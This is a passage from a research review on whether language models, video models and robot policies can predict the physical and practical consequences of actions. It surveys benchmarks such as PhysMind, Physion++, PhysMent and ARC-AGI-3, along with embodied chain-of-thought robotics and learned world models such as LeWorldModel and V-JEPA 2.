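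Their last test comes close to measuring whether a model can predict the consequences of actions. They split a company's history into three branches with different later actions, including aggressive growth and cost cutting, and checked whether each forecast was closer to the outcome of its own branch than to the others. They then subtracted the score of a forecaster that wasn't told which branch it was in. The fully trained structured model had a small but statistically clear positive margin of 0.024. Two models that predicted from the raw history had negative margins. Versions of the structured model from earlier in training showed no clear effect, although one of them had averaged 86.6 on the ordinary CEO-Bench test. A model can thus forecast a company quite accurately while hardly taking the manager's decisions into account, which makes its forecasts of little use for choosing between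 actions.

### When a model must predict before it acts

Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, made prediction a condition of acting. Their agent designs molecules that should score well on five properties, such as being easy to make. Before it may submit a molecule $x_t$ for evaluation, it has to write down the values it expects. In the full version, reinforcement learning rewards both the molecule and the forecast:

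$$r_t = (1-\alpha)\,s(x_t) + \alpha\,\big(1 - D(\hat{o}_t, o_t)\big)$$

Here $s(x_t)$ is the molecule's overall score, $D$ measures the distance between the predicted values $\hat{o}_t$ and the true values $o_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the forecast. Each version could evaluate 3,000 molecules, and the researchers ran each one five times.

| Version | Best molecule (mean ± spread over runs) |
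|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one attempt at a time | 3.97 ± 0.02 |
| The same, with prediction | 3.94 ± 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, one attempt at a time | 4.09 ± 0.20 |
| The same, with prediction | 4.15 ± 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B with tools and repeated revision | 4.07 ± 0.11 |
| The same, with prediction | 4.33 ± 0.09 |
| The same, with prior training on examples | 4.35 ± 0.10 |
| Full method, with reinforcement learning | 4.39 ± 0.13 |

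Prediction helped when the model could see how wrong its forecast had been and revise the molecule, but it made no clear difference when the model proposed a molecule without revising it. This fits the idea that comparing the forecast with the result provides useful information. The full method completed 43.6% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 30.0% without prediction.

There is little evidence that more accurate forecasts led to better molecules. Prior training on examples made the forecasts more accurate, but it raised the best score by only 0.02, far less than the spread between runs. The full method's forecasts also improved during training, but its reward also included the molecule's score, so it is hard to tell whether better forecasts improved the molecules. Committing to a forecast may matter more than its accuracy, or the extra text may help in some other way. Testing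 a version that writes irrelevant numbers before each submission would help distinguish these explanations.

### Correct turns and a strange map

High accuracy can also hide a faulty model of the environment. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all are full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

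In their main case, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, such as "north, east, east". The transformers nearly always chose a legal next turn and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by these routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Two routes to the same intersection must also allow the same continuations, and the transformers often failed a test of this. Their navigation broke down when detours forced them off their usual routes.

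Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network trained on random routes and reached a different conclusion. They found a separate direction in its hidden states for nearly every intersection. When they injected the direction for one intersection and gave the network a move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6% of cases. So the network did hold a largely accurate map of where each move leads.

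The network's errors came from losing track of its position. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the hidden state, and on unusually long rides the signal for the current intersection becomes weak, so the network predicts moves for a different one. Removing the interference from other intersections cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Many position errors still produce legal moves, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar representations. Counting legal moves therefore overstates the network's reliability.

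Beckmann and colleagues traced these failures in detail only in the network trained on random routes. However, they changed the network's hidden states and observed the effect, which is stronger evidence than a map inferred from its mistakes. Depth also seems to matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that transformers with more layers did much better on the taxi task, while wider ones hardly improved. Losing track of the current position and having a bad map can both produce bad routes. The distinction matters for chain of thought because writing down the current position could remedy the first fault but not the second.

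*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and others, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately was relying on Newton's law of gravity. The researchers trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces on the planets, then searched for a formula that fitted the forces it predicted. They got a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates the failure, reports that the network's internal representations did not encode gravitational forces even after training on 20 billion tokens.

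A network can continue an orbit by recognising the shape of the curve, but predicting what happens when something pushes the planet requires knowing the forces. The network in the orbit study was trained only on undisturbed orbits, so its training didn't reward learning about pushes. The models in *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned from records of actions and their results, which at least contain the relevant information. The orbit study is therefore a good reason to test models on unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't show that language models fail such tests.

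### Games without stated rules

In the text environments described so far, the model either had rules, examples or training runs, or was dealing with a familiar kind of software. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do by trying them. People can solve all the games.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Astra's score comes from the Foundation's Standard harness, the program that passes observations to the model and moves back to the game, and is the one suited to comparing models. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features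 for managing its context (the text available to it). Much of the gap may have come from lacking a good way to keep track of what it had already found out.

These scores are hard to explain if language models only repeat familiar plans. They are also some evidence that the models build a world model during play, since a player who learns nothing about what the actions do won't get far. But a score alone doesn't show whether the model predicted the results of several moves and compared them, or tried one move after another and remembered which ones worked.

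Success in these games is also weak evidence that a model can predict physical events. A game's rules are exact, so the same move in the same state has the same effect, and a few careful trials can show what it does. Whether coffee spills when someone pulls a book depends on how full the cup is, how rough the cover is and how fast the hand moves. These factors vary continuously, and a written description usually leaves most of them out. In Wang and Todd's game, the sink's cup is either empty or full and the water never splashes. A model could predict every state in that game and still be wrong about a real sink, so researchers also test predictions against videos of physical events.

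## Whether longer reasoning improves prediction of physical outcomes

Researchers can test physical prediction by cutting a video just before something happens and asking a model that accepts video or images what comes next. They can then check whether written reasoning helps by comparing the same model's answers with its thinking mode on and off.

### Thinking on and off

*ViSTR-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 1,340 questions about short videos. Each question has two options, so random guessing scores 50%, while always picking the most common answer in each task scores 57.9%. Six of the 15 tasks (528 questions) involve predicting an outcome: whether a basketball, football, golf or billiards shot will succeed, who will win a swimming race, or which way a person will fall. Most of the others are about what is moving or where things are. The last two columns below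 combine the six outcome tasks, weighted by number of questions.

| Correct answers | All questions, thinking off | All questions, thinking on | Outcome questions, off | Outcome questions, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.1% | 62.0% | 49.4% | 51.9% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 56.8% | 60.1% | 52.1% | 55.1% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 54.4% | 58.8% | 51.3% | 53.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
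| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.0% | 53.4% | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 54.7% | 51.9% | 49.2% |
| Always the commonest answer | 57.9% | – | 54.2% | – |
| People | 91.0% | – | 84.0% | – |

Thinking helped five of the six models overall, but it barely improved accuracy on the outcome questions, where the average rose from 50.9% to 52.2%. A score on 528 questions has a margin of error of about four points, so chance could explain any single model's change on the outcome questions. GPT-5.4 answered 79 more questions correctly with thinking on, but only 13 of those were in the outcome tasks. It improved more on questions about which way a person was turning and where an object was relative to a moving camera.

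Two other tasks resemble the cup on the book. One asks whether a tower of wooden blocks will stay up after someone removes a block, and the other asks whether lifting one stick from a pile will disturb the rest. On the towers, GPT-5.4's score rose from 46.2% to 67.5% with thinking. Always giving the more common answer scores 65.0%, so the model may simply have changed its default answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 65% with or without thinking. On the sticks, thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 45.8% to 47.0% and Opus's from 44.6% to 48.2%. Both scores with thinking were below the 54.2% from always giving the more common answer. People got 98.8% of the stick questions right.

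Telling a model how to reason hardly helped either. Li and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of steps written for each task, such as finding the ball, following its path and predicting where it will go. Overall accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.2%, but accuracy on the outcome questions fell from 50.6% to 50.0%.

An earlier comparison, *PAI-Bench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,214 multiple-choice questions about real videos. Random guessing scores 37.0% and people score 93.2%. About half the questions test physical common sense. The other half, labelled embodied reasoning, come mostly from recordings of robots, driving and people doing tasks with their hands. These questions cover, for example, whether a task is finished, what the next step should be, or whether an action is possible.

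| Correct answers | All questions, less thinking | All questions, more thinking | Embodied reasoning, less | Embodied reasoning, more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.8% | 57.3% | 58.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59.5% | 57.3% | 60.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.0% | 61.0% | 61.1% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 64.7% | 63.7% | 64.4% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 69.8% | 59.7% | 68.2% |

The Qwen models were tested with thinking off and with thinking on. GPT-5 was tested at minimal and medium reasoning effort, so it may have reasoned a little in both cases. GPT-5 gained eight points at medium effort, which is too much to attribute to chance, while the Qwen models' losses with thinking on were small. But all four Qwen models did worse with thinking on in embodied reasoning, the half that has more to do with actions.

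Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models missed fine visual details, so their reasoning lacked the information it needed, while GPT-5 could reason with images as well as text. This is plausible, but GPT-5 differs from the Qwen models in many other ways. Only some of the questions ask for a prediction, and GPT-5's gains may have come mainly from the others.

These results don't support the claim that longer reasoning generally improves physical prediction. The models tested are older than those that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so current models may do better.

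### Misreading the scene

A model can fail these tests without being bad at prediction. If it represents the ball as left of the hoop when the ball is on the right, its forecast will be wrong even if its reasoning from there is perfect. It has failed one of the four requirements for consequence modelling, representing the current state, and the test doesn't show whether it could have predicted the next state.

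Li and colleagues checked this with 20 basketball clips that they extended to show whether the ball went in. People who saw the whole clip were right every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 60%, although it no longer had to predict anything. Suppose that a model sees what happened in a share $q$ of the clips and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$q + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

which equals 60% when $q$ is only 20%. A model with eyesight that poor would score badly on the shortened clips however well it could predict. Twenty clips are too few for a precise estimate, but other results point the same way. Gemini scored 52.0% on all 1,340 questions when it saw still frames in the right order and 51.9% when the frames were shuffled, so it was making almost no use of the order of events. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models received only 16 frames from each clip in the first place.

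The researchers also read 600 of Gemini's wrong answers and assigned each a main cause. They attributed 47% to picking the wrong object, losing track of it or misjudging its motion, and 13% to misjudging spatial relations. The remaining 40% were failures to work out the outcome or the physical interaction. This breakdown relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what led to the answer. In one golf clip, the model wrote that the ball had rolled past the hole and come to rest, as if the clip had shown this. The benchmark cuts its clips before the outcome is visible, and the ball in fact went in.

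One way around the problem is to give the model the state directly, and *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its system turns a video into a simulated scene by tracking each object, reconstructing its shape, and then finding the starting speeds, friction, relative masses and bounciness that best reproduce the observed paths. A program can run the scene beyond the end of the video, or remove an object and run it again. The language model Gemini 3 Flash selects which simulations to run and answers the question.

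PhysMind was tested on 4,280 questions about CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos in which simple objects slide and collide on a table. An answer counts only if the model judges every option correctly, so random guessing scores low. All the models without a simulator wrote a chain of thought.

| Correct answers | What caused this? | What happens next? | What if an object were removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
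| Random guessing | 7.2% | 25.4% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3% | 42.7% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2% | 85.7% | 51.3% |
| PhysMind | 77.0% | 67.0% | 70.6% |

On 100 of the videos, Yang and colleagues removed the simulation but still gave Gemini the recovered paths of the objects. Its accuracy on what happens next barely changed, from 60.0% to 61.4%. On what would have happened without one of the objects, its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 16.2%, about what it scores on the full set from the video alone. Since the paths didn't help with these questions, misperceiving the video can't be the main reason Gemini fails them. Misperception may explain more of its errors about what happens next, where it scored only 42.7% from the video.

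The recovered paths contain errors, however, and lists of coordinates may be harder for a model to use than a sentence such as "the red ball is rolling towards the cube". The test also didn't compare results with and without thinking. A more direct test would describe each scene in words, including speeds and distances, and ask for the outcome with and without a chain of thought. If thinking helped there but not with the video, the main problem would be perception. The text-only environments in the previous section removed the visual problem, but their rules were much simpler than the physics of a rolling ball.

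From eight still frames of a video, GPT-5.5 predicted the next events correctly in 85.7% of cases. It also correctly answered half the questions about what would happen if an object were removed, five times the rate expected from guessing. Removing an object is a simple action, and its effects never appear in the video. The scenes are artificial and contain few objects, but these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the effects of actions.

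### Two scenes that start alike

A viewer can often predict the outcome of a collision in a video by continuing the motion on screen. Physion++, the other benchmark Yang and colleagues used, makes this harder by varying a property that isn't directly visible. In some clips, a red object first slides across the floor, and how quickly it slows down reveals its friction. A curtain then hides the scene while the objects are rearranged. When the curtain lifts, the red object slides again and a yellow one falls from above. The question is always whether the two will touch.

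Friction makes a large difference here. An object that starts at speed $v$ with friction coefficient $\mu$ slides a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second, it stops after about 1.02 metres if $\mu$ is 0.2, and after 0.51 metres if $\mu$ is 0.4. If the yellow object lands a metre away, the first one will be there to meet it and the second won't.

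The benchmark's 384 scenes form 192 matched pairs. Both scenes in a pair begin the prediction phase with the objects in the same places, but the hidden property differs, and so does the right answer. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both scenes correctly. GPT-5.5 was right on 58.1% of single scenes but only 22.4% of pairs, slightly below the 22.9% of pairs that random guessing got right.

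Single-scene accuracy hides this because a model that ignores friction gives the same answer to both scenes, and one of the two is always right. It gets 50% of the scenes and none of the pairs. Let $B$ be the share of pairs with both answers right and $O$ the share with exactly one right. Single-scene accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = B + \frac{O}{2}$$

so an accuracy of 58% is compatible with anything from 16% to 58% of pairs. The published scores are enough to work out how the pairs divide:

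| Number of pairs (of 192) | Both right | Same answer to both, so one right | Both wrong | Single scenes right (of 384) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, on average | 48 | 96 | 48 | 192 |
| Gemini 3 Flash without the video | 4 | 183 | 5 | 191 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43 | 137 | 12 | 223 |
| PhysMind | 52 | 125 | 15 | 229 |

GPT-5.5 scores about the same as random guessing on pairs, but its answers aren't random. In 137 pairs, it gave the same answer for both scenes, so the hidden property made no difference to its prediction. In the other 55, it gave different answers and got them the right way round 43 times, whereas random guessing would do so about half the time. The model apparently detects some information about friction, mass or bounciness, but in most cases it either doesn't detect it or doesn't use it.

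PhysMind's simulation did only slightly better, although its program applies the laws of friction and collision exactly. It also gave the same answer for both scenes in most pairs. Correct laws help little if the system can't estimate the friction from a few frames of video, so the perception problem affects simulators as well as language models.

### Experiments in a simulator

*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 105 scenes in a physics simulator, which models interact with only through text. A model can push an object, let time pass, read off positions and speeds, or add new objects. It might have to find out which of two spheres is hollow or how much friction a ramp has. It must answer within 5, 10, 15 or 20 rounds, each of which can include several of these operations.

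| Correct answers | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5% | 50.4% | 51.4% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.4% | 37.1% | 46.7% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.3% | 51.4% | 48.6% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 50.5% |
| GLM-5 | 46.7% | 37.7% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 39.6% | 42.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.7% | 24.8% | 35.2% | 27.6% |

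More rounds did not reliably raise scores. Gemini and Kimi roughly doubled their scores, DeepSeek R1 improved somewhat, and the rest hardly changed. Even the increases don't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because a model that runs out of rounds before answering is marked wrong. A model that experiments slowly and carefully would score higher with a larger limit even if its predictions were no more accurate.

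Some models stopped long before the limit. DeepSeek R1 was asked to find the angle at which a block starts to slide. It calculated a slope from the block's coordinates and submitted an answer after two of its five rounds, without ever tilting the ramp. Chan and colleagues conclude that models struggle with long experiments more than with the physics itself, because most models scored below 30% on hard scenes with a single physical concept. But all seven did better on hard scenes that combined several concepts. By the benchmark's definition, those scenes also need long experiments, so the length of the experiment can't explain the difference in scores between the two kinds of scene.

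Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of it. In one scene, a model correctly identified the rope under more tension and gave its number, but the answer key listed the number of the weight hanging from it. The researchers also found that the automatic marker had rejected 150 correct answers across 33 scenes because of their wording, rounding or format. The scores are thus a rough guide to how well models experiment, and a weaker guide to how well they predict, since a model can often measure the result instead of foreseeing it.

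### Reasoning or running a simulation

Wang, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly in *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*, using questions about bouncing balls and about liquids that flow past sticks into containers. One question is which container the light blue liquid would reach if someone removed the pink stick.

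In the chain-of-thought version, a language model takes the video as input and reasons in text. In the simulation version, an image generator removes the stick from the opening frame, and a video generator fine-tuned for this purpose generates a video of what follows. The language model then answers based on that video. The "simulator" is therefore a learned model that generates plausible videos and contains no equations of motion.

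Simulation did better than chain of thought on questions about imagined changes. For the liquids, it was ahead by 10 points with Gemini 3 Pro and by 17 points with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. Chain of thought did better on questions about the properties of objects, by as much as 27 points for the bouncing balls. On plain predictions, neither method was consistently ahead. In the CLEVRER results, too, a simulator helped most with questions about something that hadn't happened in the video.

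More reasoning about the generated film didn't help. When Wang and colleagues raised Gemini's reasoning effort for this step, accuracy on imagined changes to the liquids fell from 54.1% to 43.5%. It also fell in two of the other three categories and was practically unchanged in the third. The largest drop is based on only 116 questions, so its exact size is uncertain. One possible reason for the decline is that a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to reach an answer that contradicts what the film shows. Longer reasoning plainly didn't help an even smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B, which kept writing "wait" and switching between answers until it was cut off.

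They also trained a small network to choose a method for each question. With Gemini as the main model, the network sent 48% of the questions about imagined changes to the simulator, and 28% of those about properties. When they asked Gemini whether a question needed a simulation, it nearly always answered no, so its answers were a poor guide to when its own reasoning would fall short.

### What a simulator concedes to each side

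These results support LeCun's case for a separate world model, since language models answered questions about changes to a scene better when something else predicted the next states. They give less support to his particular design, JEPA, because the video generator predicts whole images, including the details that a JEPA is supposed to leave out, and PhysMind relies on equations that people wrote. PhysMind is closer to Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo, since exact code does the part that he wouldn't trust to a language model.

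PhysMind's success isn't evidence that its chain of thought simulates anything, because the simulator makes the prediction. The defenders can fairly reply that the combined system does what planning requires, and that the language model still has to decide what to change, how long to run the simulation and what the result means. GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence for their view, since it had no simulator and beat PhysMind by almost 19 points at predicting what happens next.

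A model that uses a simulator also needs its own prediction, because simulators can be wrong. In one PhysMent scene, Kimi had to predict which of two blocks would slide further after the same push. The scene file had the wrong friction values, so the block described as high-friction slid 4 metres and the other only 10 centimetres. Kimi wrote that the low-friction block should slide further, which was the expected answer, but submitted the high-friction block because it had slid further in the simulation.

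## Whether written reasoning helps robots and simulated agents act

A model that answers a question about a video has to answer before it sees what happens. A robot gets a new camera image after every movement, so it can often move a little, look again and correct itself without predicting the result. If a robot does better when it writes out its reasoning, the text may have helped it predict, but it may also have helped it locate objects or keep track of the next step.

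### What a robot writes before it moves

A vision-language-action model turns a camera image and a written instruction into a motor command. Developers start with a language model that accepts images and train it further on recordings of robots at work. OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, outputs seven tokens per movement, and each token selects one of 256 values for one component of the movement. The robot moves, takes a new picture and repeats the process, which makes the model a reactive policy in LeCun's sense.

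Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write a reasoning trace before each command, which raised the output from 7 tokens to about 350. For the instruction to put a carrot in a red bowl, a trace looked roughly like this:

| Part | Content | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put the carrot in the red bowl | Restates the instruction |
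| Plan | Go to the carrot, grasp it, go to the bowl, let go | Lists the steps |
| Subtask | The carrot is in the gripper, so go to the bowl | Describes the present state and picks a step |
| Movement | The bowl is on the right, so move right | Names the next movement |
| Positions | Pixel coordinates of the gripper and the objects | Describes the present state |

None of these lines states an action's effect. The movement line implies that going right will bring the carrot closer to the bowl, but the trace includes no alternative movements or possible failures. In the example of the cup on the book, a trace in this format could locate both objects perfectly and still specify a pull that would spill the coffee.

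The reasons in the traces were also written after the movements they explain. The robot recordings contained no reasoning, so Zawalski and colleagues generated it. A program computed which way the arm moved over the next four time steps, and Google's Gemini 1.0 then wrote a plan and a short explanation for each movement. A model trained on such text learns to give plausible reasons for a movement, which is different from choosing the movement by its predicted result.

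One variant wrote a forecast of the gripper's next four positions. It succeeded in 60% of 106 trials, compared with 69% for the ordinary version. Chance could explain the difference, and the variant also updated the object positions less often. It forecast only the robot's path, not what would happen to the objects.

### Success rates on a real arm

Zawalski and colleagues tested each system in 314 trials on a real robot arm. Some trials used a camera angle like the one in training, and the rest used a new angle. Many tasks involved unfamiliar objects or instructions.

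| Successful trials | Familiar camera angle | New camera angle |
|---|---|---|
| Octo (smaller model, no reasoning) | 21% | 16% |
| OpenVLA, no reasoning | 44% | 30% |
| RT-2-X (55 billion parameters, no reasoning) | 47% | 48% |
| OpenVLA, writes only the plan and subtask | 48% | 48% |
| OpenVLA, writes the full trace | 66% | 64% |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to about eight points, so the full trace clearly helped. From the familiar angle, writing only the plan and subtask made little difference, and most of the gain came from adding the movement and positions, the lines with the most information about what is in front of the robot.

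Correcting the reasoning text changed what the robot did. On the hardest tasks, where the success rate was 32%, a person could interrupt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT then rewrote the reasoning to include the correction, and the robot continued from the new text. Success rose by 48%, apparently in percentage points. OpenVLA without reasoning and RT-2-X received the same kind of help in their instructions but gained less. The corrections concerned where things were or what to do next, so the experiment did not test whether changing a predicted consequence would change the robot's choice.

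### Robots trained on reasoning they don't write

A robot might also do better because learning to write about gripper and object positions improves its hidden states, in which case it wouldn't need to write anything when it acts. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), whose group overlaps with the earlier one, tested this in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* by training several versions of a model on the same robot data. They ran 13,500 simulated trials per version and about 111 trials on a real arm for each of the four most important versions.

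| Version | Text written while acting | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained only on actions | None | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full reasoning | Full trace | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Trained on traces, but with the trace missing from some examples | None | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Trained first on traces, then on actions | None | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Trained on traces and actions as separate tasks at once | None | 69.3% | – |
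| Given traces to read in training, but not trained to write them | None | 70.3% | – |
| Blank tokens instead of traces | 100 to 300 blanks | 63.4–63.9% | – |

In the simulation, a robot that had learned to write traces did just as well when it skipped them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 90 simulated tasks were so uniform that the model could memorise what the trace would have contained. The real tasks varied more, and on them the robot that wrote the full trace scored 27 points higher than the standard version. A robot that trained on traces first and then wrote none gained 19 of those points. The remaining eight could be due to chance, although the full trace was clearly better than the version trained with some traces missing.

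So much of the benefit of reasoning can come from training, before the robot faces the task. When a robot writes sensible text and then acts well, much of its success may come from hidden states that would have been just as good without the text.

The results with blank tokens bear on the claim that a chain of thought helps only by adding computation. Blank tokens helped large language models with short arithmetic problems, but here they lowered success by almost four points, even though the model had trained with them. A lack of extra passes wasn't the problem, at least for this small model with one billion parameters. The content of the traces was useful, but most of it described the present scene.

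Collisions are the best candidate for evidence that written reasoning predicts consequences. When the model that could skip its traces did so on the real arm, most of its failures came from taking the wrong object or bumping into obstacles. On tasks with a raised target, such as a pot on a platform, using the full trace led to success 58% of the time, against 25% for that model without its trace and 8% for the standard version. These percentages probably come from only a dozen trials each. A robot could also avoid the platform without predicting a collision, because its trace contains "move up", a movement it has learned to associate with high targets.

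Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (2025) combines both uses of reasoning. According to Chen and colleagues, its developers first trained the underlying model on data about physical scenes and then turned it into a robot policy that reasons. This description doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributes. To measure that, someone would have to run the same system without the reasoning, as Chen and colleagues did with theirs.

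### Thinking mode in simulated rooms

General-purpose models can also control a simulated body without any robot training. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a first-person view of simulated rooms and let them choose actions such as moving forward half a metre or turning right by 15 degrees. They compared results with and without thinking for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The scores below come from their main test, and they don't state whether thinking was on for it. The scores therefore show how hard each task was, not how much thinking affected performance.

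| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: list the visible objects, where they are and what they are on | 80.5 | 79.6 | Better |
| Planning: carry out a task using ready-made commands for moving around | 68.4% | 67.9% | Better |
| Navigation: get within a metre of a visible object | 41.7% | 53.5% | Worse |
| Alignment: turn until an object is in the centre of the view | 45.1% | 39.3% | Worse |

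(The perception score combines how many of the listed items were right with how many of the right items the model listed.)

Alignment looks trivial, but it requires a small physical prediction, namely how far a turn will shift the picture. The image is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees. If those degrees run from side to side, an object $x$ pixels from the centre needs a turn of

$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{x}{320}\right)$$

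which is about 27 degrees for an object halfway between the centre and the edge. An agent that can't predict this can still turn a little and look again, but it has only 15 steps. In one of the typical failures that Peng and colleagues print, the agent turned 30 degrees to the left and then 15 degrees to the right twice, which put it back where it started.

Thinking therefore helped the agent describe the scene and order the steps, but hurt when it had to judge the effect of a movement. LeCun would expect roughly this division. Peng and colleagues suggest that long reasoning interferes with simple actions that a model would otherwise carry out intuitively.

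This result is limited evidence for a general claim. The published percentages imply about 173 alignment tasks and 144 navigation tasks, so each score has a margin of error of seven or eight points. Both models date from 2025 and have several successors. Comparing different models also suggests the opposite, at least for alignment. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored highest on both alignment (64.2%) and navigation (63.2%), whereas GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, scored 7.5% on alignment. The two OpenAI models differ in other ways, but long reasoning evidently doesn't prevent a model from aiming well.

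Peng and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a correct written description of everything in view, but it did hardly any better on the larger tasks, such as finding an object or putting it away. Misreading the scene seemed to cause many of the errors in the video tests, but here the model had more trouble deciding where to go and getting there. Help with planning and navigation improved its results when it had to explore a room or move objects.

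### One planning cycle with a learned predictor

The systems that LeCun favours do what the robot traces leave out, which is to compare the predicted results of many candidate actions. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small system of this type, with LeCun among its developers. It has 15 million parameters, and they trained it from camera images and recorded actions, without rewards. In Push-T, a simulated task, it has to push a T-shaped block into the position shown in a goal image:

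1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into vectors of 192 numbers each.
2. The program draws 300 random action sequences. Each covers 25 movements, grouped into five blocks.
3. For each sequence, the predictor computes the vector that should follow the first block, then uses that vector to compute the next, up to the fifth.
4. The program scores each sequence by the squared distance between the last predicted vector and the goal vector:

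$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_5 - z_g \rVert^2$$

5. It keeps the 30 best sequences, works out their average and spread, and draws 300 new ones from that range. It does this up to 30 times.
6. It carries out the average of the final range, takes a new image and starts again.

A full cycle can involve 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predicted states and takes less than a second. The process meets all four requirements for consequence modelling without using any text.

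Maes and colleagues report a success rate of 96.0% on Push-T, averaged over three training runs and 50 test cases. The derivative-based search that LeCun proposed in 2022 succeeded 26% of the time on the same task in its simplest form and 84% in a more refined one.

The system can only plan with the information in its vectors. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, probes recovered the cube's position from the vectors almost perfectly, but almost nothing about its orientation. A planner using those vectors can't choose actions based on how the cube is turned. Similarly, if the vectors left out how full a cup was, the planner couldn't account for a spill, however many futures it compared.

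### From simulation to a real arm

*V-JEPA 2* includes results from a real robot arm. The developers trained the model's action predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, then used it in two laboratories not shown in the video. They compared it with Octo, which they had trained further to reach goals given as images. Each figure covers 20 trials.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
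| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This is good evidence that searching a learned predictor can beat a reactive policy, though the two systems also differ in design and training data. The trials varied in difficulty. Placing the box requires grasping it first, yet the robot succeeded in 65% of the pick-and-place trials and only 25% of the grasping trials.

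In a comparison with a larger world model that generates video, V-JEPA 2 looked only one action ahead, a movement of at most about 13 centimetres, and still took 16 seconds to choose each action. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied the longer plan as three images: the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The robot worked toward these for 4, 10 and 4 steps, respectively. Nothing leads a planner that looks only one action ahead to lift the cup off the book first unless someone gives it an image of that subgoal.

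The developers name two of the method's limits as the build-up of prediction errors and the number of possible action sequences, which grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. The model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move, so they tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well.

In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel on a wider range of simulated tasks. They also tested their own system, LeWAM, which draws its candidate plans from a learned policy instead of at random, then improves them with a world model.

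| Successful trials in simulation | LeWorldModel | LeWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten tasks | 50.9% | 93.5% |
| Hanging up a tool | 35.4% | 94.7% |
| Transporting an object | 2.8% | 83.3% |
| Goals 100 steps away (average over four tasks) | 10.9% | 46.2% |

The 96% on Push-T was therefore a poor guide to other tasks. In most of the ten tasks, the goal was only 25 steps away. When the goal was 100 steps away, LeWorldModel nearly always failed and LeWAM failed more than half the time. So long tasks are also hard for systems with an explicit world model.

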